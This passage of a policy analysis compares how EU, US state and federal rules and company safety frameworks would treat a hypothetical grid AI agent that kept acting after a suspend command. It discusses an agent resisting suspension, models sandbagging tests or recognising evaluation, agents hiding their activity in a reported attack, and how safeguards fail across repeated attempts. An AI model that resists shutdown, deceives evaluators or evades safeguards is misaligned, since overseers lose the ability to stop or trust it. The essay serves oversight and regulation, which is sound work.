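A shorter deadline gives officials more time to act, but the first report will contain more guesses. At the grid company, staff would probably not know after 72 hours whether the second agent had received the suspension. They could still file the report New York requires. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Only the reasons would be difficult to give without a diagnosis.

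LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the federal bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems and would fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, the definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers any incident that involves a loss-of-control scenario or a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, with no minimum harm for either. A later House proposal, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), returns to the term "catastrophic risk" and includes a test that weighs a model's expected benefits against that risk.

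### Is the grid case reportable?

The grid company lost $2 billion and nobody was hurt. Suppose each law applied where the incident happened, and both agents ran on a frontier model.

| Rule | The suspension never arrived | The agent resisted the suspension | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, if harm to property was serious | Yes, on the same condition | The model's provider, within 15 days |
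| California | Probably not | Yes, if property losses exceeded $1 billion | The model's developer, within 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably not | As in California | The model's developer, within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not, if loss of control requires injury | As in California | The model's developer, within 72 hours |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Within its definition | Within its definition | Nobody at present |

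In Europe, the 15-day deadline for harm to property is more likely to apply than the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure, because the two-day deadline requires an *irreversible* disruption and staff restored control after nine hours. The model's provider might not know that its model was involved until the grid company told it. Signatories to the Code are asked to make such reporting easy for customers, but the Code cannot oblige customers to report.

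The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk AI *systems* is separate from its duty for models, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The duty for systems could apply to the vendor that built the grid agents. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so the vendor may not have to report yet.

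Under the American state laws, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as "property". Suppose $600 million of the loss was damaged equipment and spoiled goods, and the other $1.4 billion was lost production. If lost production is not a loss of property, only the $600 million counts, and the incident falls well below the threshold.

The second difficulty is the word "evading", which covers an agent that received the suspend command and worked around it, but not one that never received it. The Illinois amendment also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The developer could use this exclusion by arguing that the fault lay in the software that carried the suspend command.

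If a power cut had hurt even one engineer, the lost suspension might be reportable in California as a loss of control, because the state's third trigger requires neither evasion nor $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law probably requires an injury too. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists loss of control among the reportable events without mentioning injury, but legislators modelled the law on those of California and New York, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

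None of these rules requires the grid company to report, although it has the message log, the switching records and the staff who tried to stop the agent. If the agents ran on a smaller model, the state laws would not apply to anyone, however large the loss.

### What the companies' own rules cover

The state laws and the EU code require large developers to write a safety framework and let them decide much of the content. The three best-known frameworks sort models mainly by capability, but they classify loss of control differently.

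The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Loss of control is not one of them, though self-improvement is closely related. A model counts as "High" in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and as "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then deeper expert studies where the tests raise concern, and an internal advisory group reviews the results. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. A second list covers areas that OpenAI studies without the same fixed thresholds, including self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, and the undermining of safeguards.

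Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 addresses misalignment more directly, with a category based on "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further measures, the company cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. At that level, the company proposes to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. At the second level, this monitoring is no longer enough, and the framework leaves the choice of further measures to research.

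Anthropic's 2025 policy instead used a threshold for AI research, set at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to strengthen its security and write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with one built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

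The same model could therefore cross a stealth threshold at Google DeepMind while OpenAI treats it only as something to study. The grid company's agent might not cross any threshold, because the frameworks focus on catastrophic harm from a model's strongest abilities.

### When "it can't" is no longer true

A developer's simplest safety argument is that its model lacks a capability the threat requires. If a model cannot escape a closed environment, the developer does not need to establish whether it would try to. The same argument applies to every customer's use of the model.

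The argument weakens before it is certain that the model has the capability. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as miclchen notes, so a poor result may only mean that the model did not try. The EU code therefore requires test methods that reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance.

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of the harm, it has to argue either that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not attempt the harm. To show that the safeguards would work, it needs evidence such as tests by people who try to defeat them. The Code requires these tests when the decision to proceed depends on a safeguard, and it also requires a safety margin in case the model gets round the safeguard. To show that the model would not attempt the harm, the developer needs evidence about the model's propensities, which is hard to get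 if the model can tell when it is being tested.

The amount of use also starts to matter. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of unauthorised orders, and failures are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1% for one attempt and 63% for 1,000. An agent that sends 240 orders a day has 1,000 opportunities in just over four days. Assuming independence understates the risk, because an adversarial model could wait until the safeguard was at its weakest. A developer therefore needs to limit the number of attempts as well as block them, for instance by suspending the agent after the first.

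The grid company could never make the simplest argument, that its agent was unable to send switching orders, because the job required sending them. From the start, its case for safety had to rest on the suspend command and the limits on access. The Code requires signatories to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which would have been useful here. For the grid agent, one such condition is the ability to delegate work.

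### Three gaps

The largest gap in these rules is gradual loss of control. The state laws count harm from a "single incident", but no single incident occurs when engineers slowly forget how to run the schedule. The EU definition does not clearly cover this case either, because staff who depend on an agent can still technically shut it down, even if they can no longer work without it. The Code tells signatories to consider risks to democratic processes, economic security and society as a whole, and whether harm would be hard to reverse. A provider could assess dependence under those headings, but no event would trigger a reporting deadline. A regulator would do better to ask for the results of regular exercises without AI, like the grid company's.

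A second gap, particularly in Europe, is the use of models inside the developer's own company. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research or development before then. A company could have a model do AI research for a year without selling it, and that model could influence its successors throughout. The Code narrows the gap for models that do reach the market, because signatories must also assess risk during development and report how they have used a model to build, oversee or test others.

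The American states cover internal use more directly. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models* requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers' frameworks must also address the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. Illinois requires regular summaries too. But the quality of an assessment depends on how willing the company is to look for risks, and the public can't see California's summaries because developers submit them confidentially.

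The third gap concerns events that hurt nobody. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably not meet California's third trigger, since there are no reports of injuries. It would probably not meet the second either, unless property losses exceeded $1 billion. The fourth trigger fits better because some agents explored ways to conceal their activity. OpenAI would still have to decide whether they had deceived the company itself, whether its test of hacking ability was "designed to elicit" deception, and whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, the attack looks much more like a reportable event, as a serious cybersecurity breach, provided that the Code covered the models involved.

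The fourth trigger also covers only the developer's controls, so an agent that deceived only the staff of a customer, such as the grid company, would not meet it. The Code does not require signatories to report near misses in their own right either, but they must consider them when assessing risks and reviewing their frameworks.

### Britain: powers before categories

In Britain, the more basic question is whether the government could act at all. In September 2025, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Centre later addressed the government's role in *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, published on 3 February 2026. The House of Lords has also debated the subject,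 after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned that future autonomous systems might evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library.

Responsibility has since become less clear. CIISec's *Why cyber must remain at the heart of government* reports that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, decided to abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divide its work among other departments. Any plan that gave that department a role in responding to a loss of control must now assign the role to another department. If the grid incident happened in Britain during the change, the company might first have to find out which department to call, and then whether that department could order the vendor to cut off the model.

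### Fixed or flexible categories

The American thresholds are clear to everyone. A company knows in advance that an incident must cause more than 50 serious injuries to qualify, and it cannot redefine an injury when one occurs. But the effect of fixed numbers changes over time. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the law will gradually cover smaller disasters. The computing threshold will instead cover fewer models of a given capability, as developers learn to train them with less computing.

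The EU code is better at staying up to date. Signatories must keep up with the "state of the art", review their frameworks at least every 12 months and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. But signatories also define the tiers, and a company about to reach one has a commercial reason to conclude that it set the threshold in the wrong place. The code requires the company to give the EU's AI Office a justification for the change, but this is a check only if the office has the staff and the confidence to disagree. Anthropic's change of policy shows how quickly a company can withdraw a commitment that nobody else can enforce.

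Illinois partly combines the two approaches. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state agency will report on incidents and recommend updates to the Act. The agency must also identify federal rules that are at least as strict, so that a developer can follow those instead. Voluntary federal practices presumably would not qualify, since they impose no requirements.

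It is best for the law to fix the facts that trigger a report and leave the technical tiers open to revision. Capabilities will change in ways that legislators cannot predict, but it will still be possible to check in a log whether an operator tried to stop an agent and failed. A law could require operators of critical infrastructure to report within 72 hours whenever an AI agent kept acting after someone tried to stop it, regardless of the model's size, the agent's motive or the damage. The grid company would have had to report the nine hours whether the suspension was lost or resisted, even if the night had been mild.
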